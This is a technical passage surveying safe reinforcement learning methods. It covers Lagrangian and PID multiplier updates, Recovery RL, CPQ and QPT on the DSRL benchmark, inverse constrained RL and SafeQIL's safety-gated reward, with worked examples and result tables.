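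Later results are mixed. Spoor and colleagues compared the ordinary update with a controller that had the proportional term but not the derivative one. They measured the share of training steps on which agents exceeded the limit after first meeting it:

| Task | Ordinary update | With proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | never met the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
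| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

λ moved more smoothly with the controller, but that didn't always make the agent safer. They tried only one set of controller settings, so better tuning might have helped. Sootla and colleagues did tune theirs extensively in their work on Sauté RL, and found no significant difference between the PID and ordinary versions. Their figures also show how much an average can hide. In one driving task, the PID agent's average cost during training was 13.7, but a tenth of episodes cost at least 48.

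Researchers are still looking for a better controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes one that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and shows that the ordinary and PID updates can be written as special cases of it. The experiments were all in simulation. Other methods limit cost in each state by using a neural network to set a separate λ for each one. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillations worse, because changing the network for one state also changes λ in others.

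### Blocking actions with a safety critic

A separate critic can also veto actions. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train a critic to predict the risk of a violation. The cost c is 1 in a violation state and 0 elsewhere, and an episode ends at the first violation, so the risk obeys

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk × (average Q_risk at the next step)

With γ_risk = 1, the risk value is the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint. The reward critic can keep a lower discount factor, so the designer can give distant dangers more weight than distant rewards.

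At each step, a task policy proposes an action. If the action's predicted risk is above a threshold, a recovery policy trained to minimise risk acts instead. The task policy learns only from the task reward. Suppose the shortcut carries a 30% risk and the threshold is 10%. If the shortcut's reward were 1,200 instead of 12, a penalty of 5 would no longer affect the choice, but the recovery policy would still intervene.

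This arrangement creates a problem for learning. Suppose the task policy proposes the shortcut and the recovery policy takes the detour. If the learner records the detour as the action, the task policy never learns what its proposal led to and may keep making it. Recovery RL therefore records the outcome under the proposed action, so the task policy learns that proposing the shortcut leads to the detour.

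Thananjeyan and colleagues first train the critic and recovery policy on recorded examples of violations, so the robot needs to cause fewer itself. They compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on the ratio of task successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in six simulated settings, and 3 times higher on a physical robot. But SMBPO also kept violations low with a single penalised critic, so a second critic isn't essential.

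Abrupt switches between two policies can make a robot jitter. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) instead samples up to 200 candidate actions and, from those whose safety value clears a threshold, picks the one closest to the action originally proposed. If none clears it, the filter uses the action from a policy trained only for safety.

All these filters depend on the critic judging the action correctly. *SEVI* (2026), a method for physical robots, therefore calls its recovery policy both when an action looks risky and when the critic has too little data to judge it. The recovery policy learns from recorded corrections, because practising recoveries near the point of failure could break the robot.

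### How Constraints Penalized Q-learning works

CPQ is designed for offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and can't try anything out. One obvious approach is to train two critics, limit the cost value, and add a second constraint that keeps the policy close to the log. Xu and colleagues argue that these constraints can conflict when the log contains unsafe actions. Deleting the unsafe episodes removes the conflict but also discards many harmless, well-rewarded steps in them.

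CPQ starts by giving unfamiliar actions a high cost value. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns which actions are typical of the log in each state. When the current policy proposes an action that doesn't fit, CPQ treats it as outside the data. It then trains the cost critic to minimise

(Bellman error)² − α × (average Q_c of actions outside the data)

The second term raises the cost values of unfamiliar actions. The algorithm increases the weight α until those values exceed 1.5 times the limit. With a limit of 30, an unfamiliar action gets a cost value of about 45 or more, even if it is harmless.

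CPQ then trains the reward critic towards the target

r + γ × g × Q_r(s′, a′)

where a′ is the policy's next action. The gate g is 1 if Q_c(s′, a′) is within the limit and 0 otherwise. An action therefore gets no credit for future reward that the agent could collect only by going over the limit or by acting outside the data.

When CPQ updates the policy, it applies the same gate to the current action and maximises g × Q_r(s, a). At the fork, the shortcut's cost value of 1 exceeds the limit of 0.1, so the shortcut scores 0 and CPQ chooses the detour, which scores 8.

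Xu and colleagues first tried the Lagrangian score Q_r − λQ_c at this stage, but it worked poorly because the inflated cost values also distorted the cost values of nearby actions. The gate is less sensitive to this distortion because it depends only on whether a cost value is above or below the limit.

But this kind of gate has its own weaknesses. With a limit of 30, raising an action's cost value from 29.9 to 30.1 drops its score from its full reward value to 0. The best policy often uses most of its permitted cost, so many of its actions will have cost values close to the limit, where a small error in the critic can open or close the gate. If every available action is over the limit, they all score 0, so the policy can't rank an action with a cost of 31 above one with a cost of 300. A Lagrangian score would still favour the lower-cost action.

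### When zero is not pessimistic

Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. No future can then be worth less than 0, so replacing the value of an unsafe future with 0 is as pessimistic as possible. If rewards can be negative, the replacement may make an unsafe action look better.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. The detour takes eight steps and is worth −8, while the shortcut takes three and is worth −3. Without a safety measure, the shortcut scores 5 points higher. Suppose the shortcut's second step is over the cost limit. The gate replaces the −2 that remains after the first step with 0, so the shortcut's Q-value rises to −1, which is 7 points higher than the detour's. When CPQ updates the policy, it also gates the shortcut itself, giving it a score of 0 against −8 for the detour. Even a dangerous route of 20 steps, worth −20, would score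 0 and rank above the detour.

One solution is to replace an unsafe future with the lowest possible value, r_min/(1 − γ), instead of 0. For a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, this is −100. Adding 1 to every reward instead would make 0 the lowest possible value, but each step would then give a reward of 0, and the agent would have no reason to reach its goal quickly. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if it changes every policy's return by the same amount, which isn't true when some policies finish sooner than others.

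### CPQ's results on the DSRL benchmark

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots: a hopper, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. They defined cost as the torque applied by the motors, because high torque shortens motor life. Each log contained two million steps, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. CPQ earned more reward than the other offline methods while staying within its cost limit of 30. On some tasks its cost stayed well below the limit because the autoencoder had misclassified some familiar actions as unfamiliar, which made the policy give up reward without becoming safer.

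*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) made a broader test possible by introducing DSRL. It contains logs for 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, 8 from Bullet-Safety-Gym and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive. DSRL scales reward so that 0 and 1 correspond to the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. It divides cost by the limit, so a policy counts as safe if its cost score is 1 or less. It ranks policies by safety first and compares reward only among the safe ones.

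*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) notes that the DSRL criterion, like the constraint in a CMDP, limits only the average cost of an episode.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most recent full comparison, covering CPQ and several other methods on all 38 tasks with a cost limit of 10. CPQ met the limit on 27 tasks, but often by doing almost nothing. On the nine driving tasks, its cost was close to 0 and its average reward was −0.05, lower than that of the worst episode in the logs. On Safety-Gymnasium, however, it exceeded the limit on 11 of 21 tasks, in one case with a cost more than 12 times the limit.

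Another group found CPQ similarly overcautious in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where it scored 0.01 and 0.00 for reward on two tasks with a four-legged robot and incurred no cost on either. The hard gate may explain part of this caution, because the policy has little left to maximise if the critic wrongly puts most actions over the limit. The gate also does nothing to discourage a dangerous action that the critic wrongly puts under the limit.

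Lagrangian methods did worse at keeping to the limit. BCQ-Lagrangian, which combines an offline learning method with two critics and a PID multiplier, kept to it on only 15 of the 38 tasks. In live training, the agent can measure its cost and correct λ, but offline it has to rely on the critic's estimate. If the critic predicts a cost of 8 when the true cost is 20, λ falls when it should rise.

### The Q-learning Penalized Transformer

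The Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT) of Hu and colleagues uses both critics in training and again when it chooses actions. Its policy is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. The policy receives the last ten steps and two targets, one for the reward the agent should still earn and one for the cost it may still incur. It learns by imitating the actions in the log, with the targets set to the reward and cost that actually followed them.

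Imitation alone would also reproduce bad actions, so the training loss includes both critics:

imitation error − α₁Q_r + α₂Q_c

The weights α₁ and α₂ adjust for the typical size of each critic's values, so that large rewards don't automatically outweigh cost.

Some return and cost targets can't both be met. Suppose the designer asks for a return of 100 at a cost of no more than 10, but the best logged episode within that cost has a return of only 60. In such cases, QPT adds a copy of that episode to the training data and labels it with the targets of 100 and 10. So the policy learns to fall short on return rather than exceed the cost limit when it can't meet both.

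At each step of a new episode, QPT generates 50 candidate actions by varying the reward target while keeping the cost target fixed. It discards those whose cost value exceeds the remaining budget and takes the one with the highest reward value. It then subtracts the cost it has just incurred from the budget. QPT's budget resembles the one in Sauté RL, except that QPT uses it to filter actions instead of imposing a penalty.

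The filter isn't exact, because the cost critic discounts future costs while the budget counts them in full. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 0.1 on each of the next 200 steps adds up to 20, but its discounted value is only about 8.7. An action with these costs would pass the filter with 10 left in the budget, although it would eventually use 20.

QPT stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks. The table gives its results and those of four other methods from the same comparison. CDT uses a similar transformer without critics, and BC-Safe imitates only the logged episodes that stayed within the limit.

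| Method | Tasks within the limit | Reward, Safety-Gymnasium | Reward, Bullet-Safety-Gym | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| CDT | 23 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| CPQ | 27 | 0.24 | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| BC-Safe | 37 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| QPT | 38 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The average rewards include tasks on which a method broke the limit, which is why CDT seems to do best on Safety-Gymnasium. BC-Safe, which has no critic, is the most informative comparison. It was almost as safe as QPT, and its reward was only slightly lower on two of the three groups of tasks. In the third, driving, QPT's reward was about twice as high. On two tasks where a car had to press buttons, QPT stayed within the limit but wasn't useful, with rewards of −0.15 and −0.33.

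The results may also overstate performance somewhat. Hu and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest reward among those that met the limit. Choosing it requires trials in the environment, which someone who has only a log can't run. Each figure is an average over three training runs with 20 episodes each, and several of QPT's costs were within 2% of the limit.

Their tests with parts of QPT removed show what each critic contributes. On a task where a hopping robot had to limit its speed, the transformer trained without critics had a reward of 0.54 and a cost of 0.65. Adding only the reward critic to training raised these to 0.85 and 0.99. Adding only the cost critic lowered them to 0.15 and 0.22. With both critics in training, the reward was 0.69 and the cost was 0.51. Also using the critics to choose among candidate actions improved these scores to 0.88 and 0.45. On a difficult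 driving task, using the critics to choose actions made almost no difference.

The paper also includes a theorem that bounds how far QPT's reward and cost can be from the best possible. It provides little independent support, because its proof assumes that training with the critics makes good actions more likely. The theorem also requires an environment with almost no randomness.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

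CPQ's treatment of unfamiliar actions is related to the pessimism of Conservative Q-learning, which trains its only critic to minimise

(Bellman error)² + α × (average Q_r of the policy's actions − average Q_r of logged actions)

If a log of motorway driving contains only gentle steering, conservative Q-learning gives a sudden swerve a low reward value, while CPQ gives it a high cost value. Either way, the agent steers gently. Xu and colleagues explain that they didn't simply reverse the signs and raise the cost of everything the policy does, because this would also have raised the cost of familiar, safe actions once the policy had learned to choose them. CPQ therefore needs a detector for unfamiliar actions, and the detector's mistakes matter a great deal.

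Conservative Q-learning is still a common baseline. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a successor that learns from several steps of reward at a time. It performed substantially better than the original, and training took about 4% longer in a test on a simulated hopper.

Both CPQ and Conservative Q-learning compare actions in states that appear in the log. Xu and colleagues explicitly set aside unfamiliar states, since every state used in training comes from the data. Once in use, however, the agent can reach states that are not in the log. Suppose someone trains a cleaning robot on a log from one floor of a building, then puts it at the top of a staircase. Driving forward is the most common action in the log, but the state is new. The critics' values and the detector's classification of actions as normal are both extrapolations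 there.

Pessimism about states would give the top of the staircase a low value whatever the robot did there. The Bellman update would then lower the value of any action known to lead there. But the learner must know where the action leads, and a fixed log has no record of that for actions nobody took. An offline method therefore needs either pessimism about actions or a model that predicts their outcomes, as in MOReL.

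An agent that learns by acting needs such guesses less, because it can try an action and see which state follows. It also enters unfamiliar states far more often. SafeQIL learns this way, which helps explain why it judges safety by whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations.

### What an adjustable limit requires

A single score needs only one kind of critic and still ranks the agent's options when all of them are bad. With two critics, the designer must also choose a threshold or a way to update λ, and errors in either critic can affect the decision. A separate safety critic is most worth the extra work when a regulator or another outside party sets the safety limit, or when the limit is likely to change.

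Having two critics isn't enough to make the limit adjustable, however. CPQ's reward critic learns with the gate in place, so its values depend on the limit used in training. A designer who changes the limit can reuse the logged data but has to retrain the critics. QPT trains its reward and cost critics without a gate and gives the policy a cost target as an input, so Hu and colleagues could change the limit without retraining. In their tests, QPT's cost generally followed the new target. CDT also adapted, and it earned more than QPT on two button-pressing tasks, but only by exceeding the limit further. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also trains its reward and cost critics separately and makes its policy depend on a budget.

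All of these methods need logged or measured costs. A learner that never sees the cost could still train a second critic on an estimated penalty, such as SafeQIL's safety reward, but the designer couldn't know how many real violations a limit of 10 on that estimate would permit. An adjustable limit is useful only if its units correspond to actual harm, and demonstrations of safe behaviour alone don't provide such units.

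## How can demonstrations show what is safe when no one states the rules?

A recording of safe behaviour shows which rewards the expert passed up, though it doesn't measure harm. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. An agent earns more the faster it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is the shorter route. In the real world a lion sits on the lower bridge, so the expert takes the upper one. The agent's training simulator has no lion, so an agent that learns only from reward takes the lower bridge, and the lion eats it in the real world. An agent that had watched the expert take the longer route could have inferred that something was wrong with the shorter one.

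*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) as inferring from expert demonstrations the implicit constraints that the experts obey. The learner can practise in the environment and receives the task reward but no information about costs. In the older field of inverse reinforcement learning, the learner has to infer the reward itself. Anwar and colleagues argue that a reward for the main task is often easy to write down, but a list of things to avoid along the way is not.

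### What a missed reward implies

An expert who always takes the detour at the fork gives up 4 points of reward on every trip. If the expert is getting as much reward as the constraints allow, the shortcut must break one of them.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the inference formally. For each action the expert never chooses, they compare the expert's reward with the reward from taking that action and then following the expert's policy. If the action would earn more, it must also lead to more cost, because otherwise the expert could have done better. If it would earn no more, the expert had no reason to choose it, and the paper's definition allows no extra cost for it.

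Forbidding the shortcut's first step, its middle state or its last step would each explain the detour, and so would forbidding all three. Which of these is forbidden matters when another route passes through one of those states. ICRL methods generally look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, but that set can miss real dangers. Suppose a third route from the fork is worth 5 and crosses a landslide. The expert would ignore this route with or without the landslide, so the smallest set does not forbid it. The omission is harmless until someone reuses the constraints with a reward that makes the third route attractive.

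The inference also assumes that the expert cares about the same reward as the learner. If a driver takes a detour for the view, a learner that doesn't value the view will infer that the shortcut is dangerous.

### The maximum-likelihood method

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a statistical estimate. They assume that the expert usually, but not always, picks high-reward trajectories. A trajectory τ that breaks no constraint has probability

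p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z

where r(τ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(r) over all permitted trajectories. A trajectory that breaks a constraint has probability zero.

With no constraints, an expert at the fork would take the detour on 1.8% of trips, so the probability of ten detours in a row would be below 10⁻¹⁷. If the shortcut is forbidden, that probability is 1. A constraint doesn't change the demonstrations' rewards, so it can make the demonstrations more likely only by reducing Z. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible from other trajectories without ruling out any demonstration.

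Taken literally, this rule forbids everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding constraints one at a time. Each candidate forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment, such as a type of terrain. The algorithm adds the candidate that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated trajectories. After any number of rounds, the chosen constraints provably remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

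They tested the method on a 9 × 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. The stopping threshold mattered most when data were scarce. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm could match the demonstrated trajectories closely while inferring many constraints that didn't exist.

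In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers first estimated a reward from walks without the obstacle, then looked for constraints on a grid of one-foot squares. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three free ones. A lower threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle, but could have wrongly marked more free squares.

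The method requires demonstrations without violations, and its formula is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to random outcomes. Their algorithm also estimates how much risk the expert tolerates.

### Replacing the list with a neural network

Checking candidates one by one is impossible when a robot's state is a hundred continuous numbers. Anwar and colleagues instead train a network φ(s, a) that outputs a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 if the action seems permitted in that state. The cost of a step is 1 − φ(s, a). SafeQIL's discriminator, also written φ, takes only the state as input.

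Training alternates between two steps. First, the agent learns a policy that earns as much reward as it can while keeping this cost low, using the Lagrangian method. Then the network is adjusted in the direction

(average gradient of log φ over expert trajectories) − (average gradient of log φ over the agent's trajectories)

which raises φ where the expert goes and lowers it where the agent goes. At the fork, the agent starts with the shortcut. The update lowers φ there, the shortcut becomes costly and the agent switches to the detour. Once the agent and the expert behave alike, the two averages cancel and φ stops changing. The route past the landslide attracts neither of them, so no update acts on it directly, although a network may generalise to it from other states.

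An extra term in the training objective pushes φ towards 1 everywhere, which limits the number of constraints. Training a new policy for every update of φ would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse the agent's old trajectories for several updates. They reweight the trajectories to account for the changes in φ, and stop reusing them when the policy that produced them is too out of date.

One test of ICRL used a reward that the agent could exploit. The agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track, and it earned 3 points each time it moved onto a tile marked with a dollar. An agent trained on reward alone moved back and forth onto the same tile. With one expert demonstration, ICRL learned to go round the track. It also matched the expert on two simulated robots that could move backwards more easily than forwards but were not allowed to go more than 3 units backwards. The learned constraints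 then transferred to a different robot and to a four-legged robot with two legs disabled.

Other papers keep the alternation but change what they infer. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) infers soft constraints instead of hard ones. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses an inferred constraint to train a control barrier function, which engineers use to keep a controller inside a safe region. *ILCL* (2025) infers rules about order and timing. A network whose only inputs are the present state and action can't represent a rule like "never open the valve before closing the pump" unless the state records whether the pump has been closed.

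### A distribution instead of a single estimate

A single value of φ doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), which estimates a probability distribution over φ for each state and action. Its network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but the second is about three times narrower, as it should be when there is more data.

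Training maximises the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrations minus a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution. The penalty discourages unnecessary constraints and unjustified certainty. During policy training, VICRL draws values of φ from the learned distribution and requires the agent to respect all of them, which makes it more cautious where φ is uncertain. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead lets the designer choose a confidence level, and aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

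A method that uses a distribution over constraints or a size penalty can still infer the wrong constraints. Liu, Luo and colleagues tested VICRL and other methods in four 7 × 7 grid worlds. Most of the methods, including VICRL, learned policies close to the expert's but usually recovered more constraints than the environment contained, so an agent can behave correctly in training while being wrong about what is forbidden.

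### How one score can be too strict and too lenient

When φ replaces a yes-or-no constraint, the maximum-likelihood formula gives each trajectory the score

exp(r(τ)) × φ(s₁, a₁) × φ(s₂, a₂) × …

with one factor for every step. Papadopoulos and Vouros built SafeQIL partly in response to this score. They object that it is very strict, since one unfamiliar step can make a whole trajectory look unsafe, but also that a high reward can make a doubtful trajectory look promising. The two complaints seem to contradict each other, yet both can be true of the same formula.

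Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each with φ = 0.99. The product of these values is about 0.00004, so the whole run appears infeasible even though each step looks almost certainly safe. This matters when we compare the run with a demonstrated run whose φ stays close to 1 throughout. If all other runs had the same product, the factor would cancel when we divide by Z.

Taking logarithms turns the score into

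r(τ) + log φ(s₁, a₁) + log φ(s₂, a₂) + …

so each doubt now has a price in units of reward. The 1,000 steps at 0.99 cost 10 points in total. A single step at φ = 0.5, which is as likely to be unsafe as safe, costs only 0.69. At the fork, the shortcut's extra 4 points outweigh the doubt unless φ at the middle state is below e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. The score would favour the shortcut even if the network put the chance that the middle state is safe at only 2%.

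The formula can therefore make an agent too cautious or too reckless, depending on the scale of the reward. A loss of 10 points would determine the agent's choice at the fork, but would barely affect the behavior of a running robot that earns 3,000 points per episode.

Liu, Luo and colleagues also define a trajectory cost, 1 minus the product of the φ values, and limit its average. Extra reward can't make up for exceeding that limit, so the only danger here is that the limit is too strict. After one step with φ = 0, the cost stays at its maximum of 1 whatever happens next, so the agent can't lower it by leaving the hazard. This supports another of Papadopoulos and Vouros's objections, that judging whole trajectories gives an agent no reason to recover.

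### What the ICRL methods do in training

The criticism applies more to the published formulas than to the algorithms. Anwar and colleagues list a separate cost critic with a discount factor of 0.99 in their settings, and they sum the gradient for φ over individual steps. Liu, Luo and colleagues define the trajectory cost in their text, but their training algorithm records a cost at every step and adjusts a multiplier λ. With step costs and this discount factor, one step at φ = 0 gives a discounted cost of 1 and 100 steps give about 63, so the agent has a reason to leave.

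The penalty for doubt is also different. A step at φ = 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.5λ, which is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 50 when λ = 100. Reward can offset this penalty early in training, when λ is small, but less easily once λ has risen.

The cost limit can still make the method strict. Anwar and colleagues describe a very small limit and set it to 0 in their listed settings. Their network's output never quite reaches 1, so every policy has some positive cost. With a limit of 0, the usual update rule can therefore only raise λ, and an agent that trains for long enough will give up more and more reward to avoid smaller and smaller costs.

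Both papers tested the logarithmic formula directly, as a baseline that trains an agent on the reward r + log φ with no multiplier. In Anwar and colleagues' first experiments, the baseline did as well as ICRL. When they transferred its constraints to the two new robots, the robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraints, apparently because the transferred constraints forbade far too much.

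Liu, Luo and colleagues compared this baseline with ICRL and VICRL on five robot tasks and two driving tasks. They generated the demonstrations with agents that had been given the constraints, so that the true constraints would be known. The table gives the share of test runs with a violation and the reward collected before any violation.

| Task | Violations: r + log φ | Violations: ICRL | Violations: VICRL | Reward: r + log φ | Reward: ICRL | Reward: VICRL |
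|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 40% | 0% | 3,478 | 3,025 | 3,806 |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7,214 | 8,546 | 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 100% | 73% | 39% | 0.85 | 1.02 | 6.64 |
| Walker | 0% | 19% | 7% | 28 | 127 | 93 |
| Swimmer | 42% | 88% | 59% | 578 | 64 | 191 |
| Driving, speed limit | 14% | 31% | 24% | −19.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Driving, safe distance | 19% | 41% | 31% | −17.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

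The baseline was too cautious on some tasks and not cautious enough on others. The walker never broke the constraint but barely moved, and the car had the fewest violations but often drove off the road. The pendulum broke its constraint on every run. It earned 1 point per step on the left and 0.1 on the right, and had to avoid going too far left. At φ = 0.5, a step on the left would still have been worth 0.31 after the penalty, more than a step on the right. That may explain the pendulum's violations, though the paper doesn't report the values of φ.

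VICRL performed best overall, but no method was best in every environment. Even VICRL, which is meant to learn safety, broke the constraint in more than half of the swimmer's runs.

### Learned penalties in a new environment

If λ and the cost are multiplied together, a learner could infer the product directly, as a correction to the reward. Yue and colleagues call this inverse reward correction. It is simpler than ICRL because the learner no longer has to find the policy, the multiplier and the cost function at the same time. Their upper bound on the number of samples it needs is lower than the bound for ICRL by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

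A correction learned this way can stop working when the environment changes. Suppose the learner at the fork infers a correction of −5 for the middle state, which is enough to make the detour better. If someone then raises the reward for each step of the shortcut from 4 to 6, the shortcut is worth 18 − 5 = 13 and the agent takes it. The learner could infer from the demonstrations only that the penalty had to exceed 4, the extra reward the expert passed up. An inferred hard constraint would still keep the agent out of the middle state, whatever the new rewards.

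Yue and colleagues tested this in four grid worlds. They inferred constraints or corrections with a reward of 1 at the goal, then raised that reward to between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random move to 10%. They learned corrections faster than constraints, but the corrections led to unsafe policies in the new environments, while the costs inferred by ICRL kept the agents safe. The guarantee covers only hard constraints, and only places that are forbidden in both environments.

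Researchers continue to work on inferring constraints separately from reward, as in two 2026 papers, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. The second addresses the same setting as SafeQIL, where every example is safe.

### Known constraints, or no constraints at all

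Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, address the opposite case, where the designer can list the constraints but doesn't know the expert's reward. They assume that the expert follows a soft policy, so Q-values can be inferred from behaviour. At a temperature of 1, the gap between two actions' Q-values equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An expert who takes the detour on 98% of trips and the shortcut on the rest must value the detour about 3.9 points above the shortcut. The Bellman equation then gives the rewards behind those values, and the learned policy can exclude any action that the hard constraints forbid.

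ICRL would infer from the same trips that the shortcut is forbidden, while inverse Q-learning would infer that the detour is more rewarding. Only prior knowledge of the reward or the constraints distinguishes these explanations. Kalweit and colleagues' method was up to several orders of magnitude faster than earlier maximum-entropy methods on a standard benchmark. In a traffic simulator, it learned to change lanes competently from the equivalent of 30 minutes of demonstrations.

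A learner can also stay close to the expert's behaviour without trying to explain it. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) does this with SCOPIL, a predecessor of SafeQIL. SCOPIL uses SAC to maximise reward while keeping the distance between the agent's policy and the demonstrations within a limit δ. The distance is the average of −log π(a) over the expert's recorded actions, so it is large when the agent is unlikely to choose those actions.

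SCOPIL enforces the limit by dual gradient descent. Like other Lagrangian methods, it adjusts a multiplier, but it does so according to the distance from the demonstrations instead of a cost. An entropy bonus in both parts of the objective keeps the agent from copying the recorded actions too rigidly.

The test was a game in which the agent tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole without crossing a line or entering a circle. After 40 demonstrations, SCOPIL averaged 0.09 violations per game, compared with 1.54 for ICRL and 1.99 for plain SAC. It earned slightly less reward than either. The demonstrators had passed the circle on both sides, and ICRL's classifier seems to have blended the two routes into one that went through the circle. With nine constraints on the board instead of two, SCOPIL averaged 1.71 violations.

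The games began from the same positions as the demonstrations, which favours imitation. SCOPIL measures distance from the expert only in states the expert visited. If the marble rolls somewhere no demonstrator took it, the imitation term does not directly guide it back, and the Q-values there reflect only the task reward.

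## How does SafeQIL score an action by reward and safety together?

Unlike SCOPIL, SafeQIL gives the agent a direct reason to return from states no demonstrator visited. Papadopoulos and Vouros give every state, even one that appears in no demonstration, a reward that depends on how safe it looks. The Bellman equation then carries these rewards back to the values of the actions that lead to those states.

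### The reward for a single step

At each step, the agent receives

R = I × r_d + (1 − I) × r_s

where r_d is the task reward, r_s is the safety reward, and I is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how safe the present state is. In a state that is certainly safe, the agent collects the task reward and nothing else. In one that is certainly unsafe, it gets only the penalty, however much task reward is on offer. In between, I works as a gate on the task reward.

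SafeQIL bases both I and r_s on its discriminator φ, which estimates how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations rather than from the learner. It uses φ as the gate and log φ as the safety reward, so

R = φ × r_d + (1 − φ) × log φ

The logarithm is 0 at φ = 1 and falls without limit as φ approaches 0. A step with a task reward of 4 scores 3.59 at φ = 0.9, 1.65 at φ = 0.5, −1.67 at φ = 0.1 and −4.52 at φ = 0.01.

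SafeQIL's blended Q-value, or promise, is the expected discounted sum of these rewards. Papadopoulos and Vouros distinguish their method from reward shaping, in which the designer knows the cost function. For a fixed φ, the promise is the ordinary Q-value for the reward R, so the two methods differ in where the penalty comes from.

The reward at each step depends on the agent's current state, not the next one. An agent that steps from a safe state into a hazard therefore receives the full task reward for that step and the penalty one step later. With γ = 0.99 this delay hardly matters, unless the episode ends on the step into the hazard, in which case the agent never receives the penalty.

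### Why turning back can score well

The safety reward depends only on the state, so an agent in a doubtful state receives the same penalty whatever it does. Its choice therefore depends on the task reward it can still collect and on where each action leads.

Suppose the agent is in a state with φ = 0.1 and has four steps left, with no discounting. If it presses on, it earns a task reward of 4 per step but stays in states with φ = 0.1. If it turns back, it earns nothing on the first step and then 1 per step for three steps in demonstrated states, where φ = 1. By task reward alone, pressing on wins by 16 to 3. The blended values are

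- pressing on: 4 × (−1.67) = −6.7
- turning back: −2.07 + 3 = 0.9

The highest-ranked action is now to turn back, although the agent has seen no demonstration of how to recover. The agent only has to discover by trial that turning back leads to familiar states.

### Multiplying against adding

A designer could also add log φ to the task reward and leave out the gate. This is the trajectory-level score in logarithms, and Anwar and colleagues tested it as a baseline. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) also adds a discriminator term to the task reward, but it reverses the sign convention, so a low output D indicates good behaviour. The agent receives r − α log D, which gives it a bonus for resembling good trajectories.

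We can use the two formulas to compare Papadopoulos and Vouros's gate with addition, which they don't do themselves. The table gives the task reward at which a doubtful step is worth zero.

| φ | Adding log φ | SafeQIL's gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 20.7 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 456 |

Under addition, the task reward has to equal −log φ. Under the gate, it has to be (1 − φ)/φ times that amount, because only a fraction φ of the reward counts. The two required rewards are equal at φ = 0.5. The gate requires less reward than addition when the state is probably safe and far more when it is probably unsafe.

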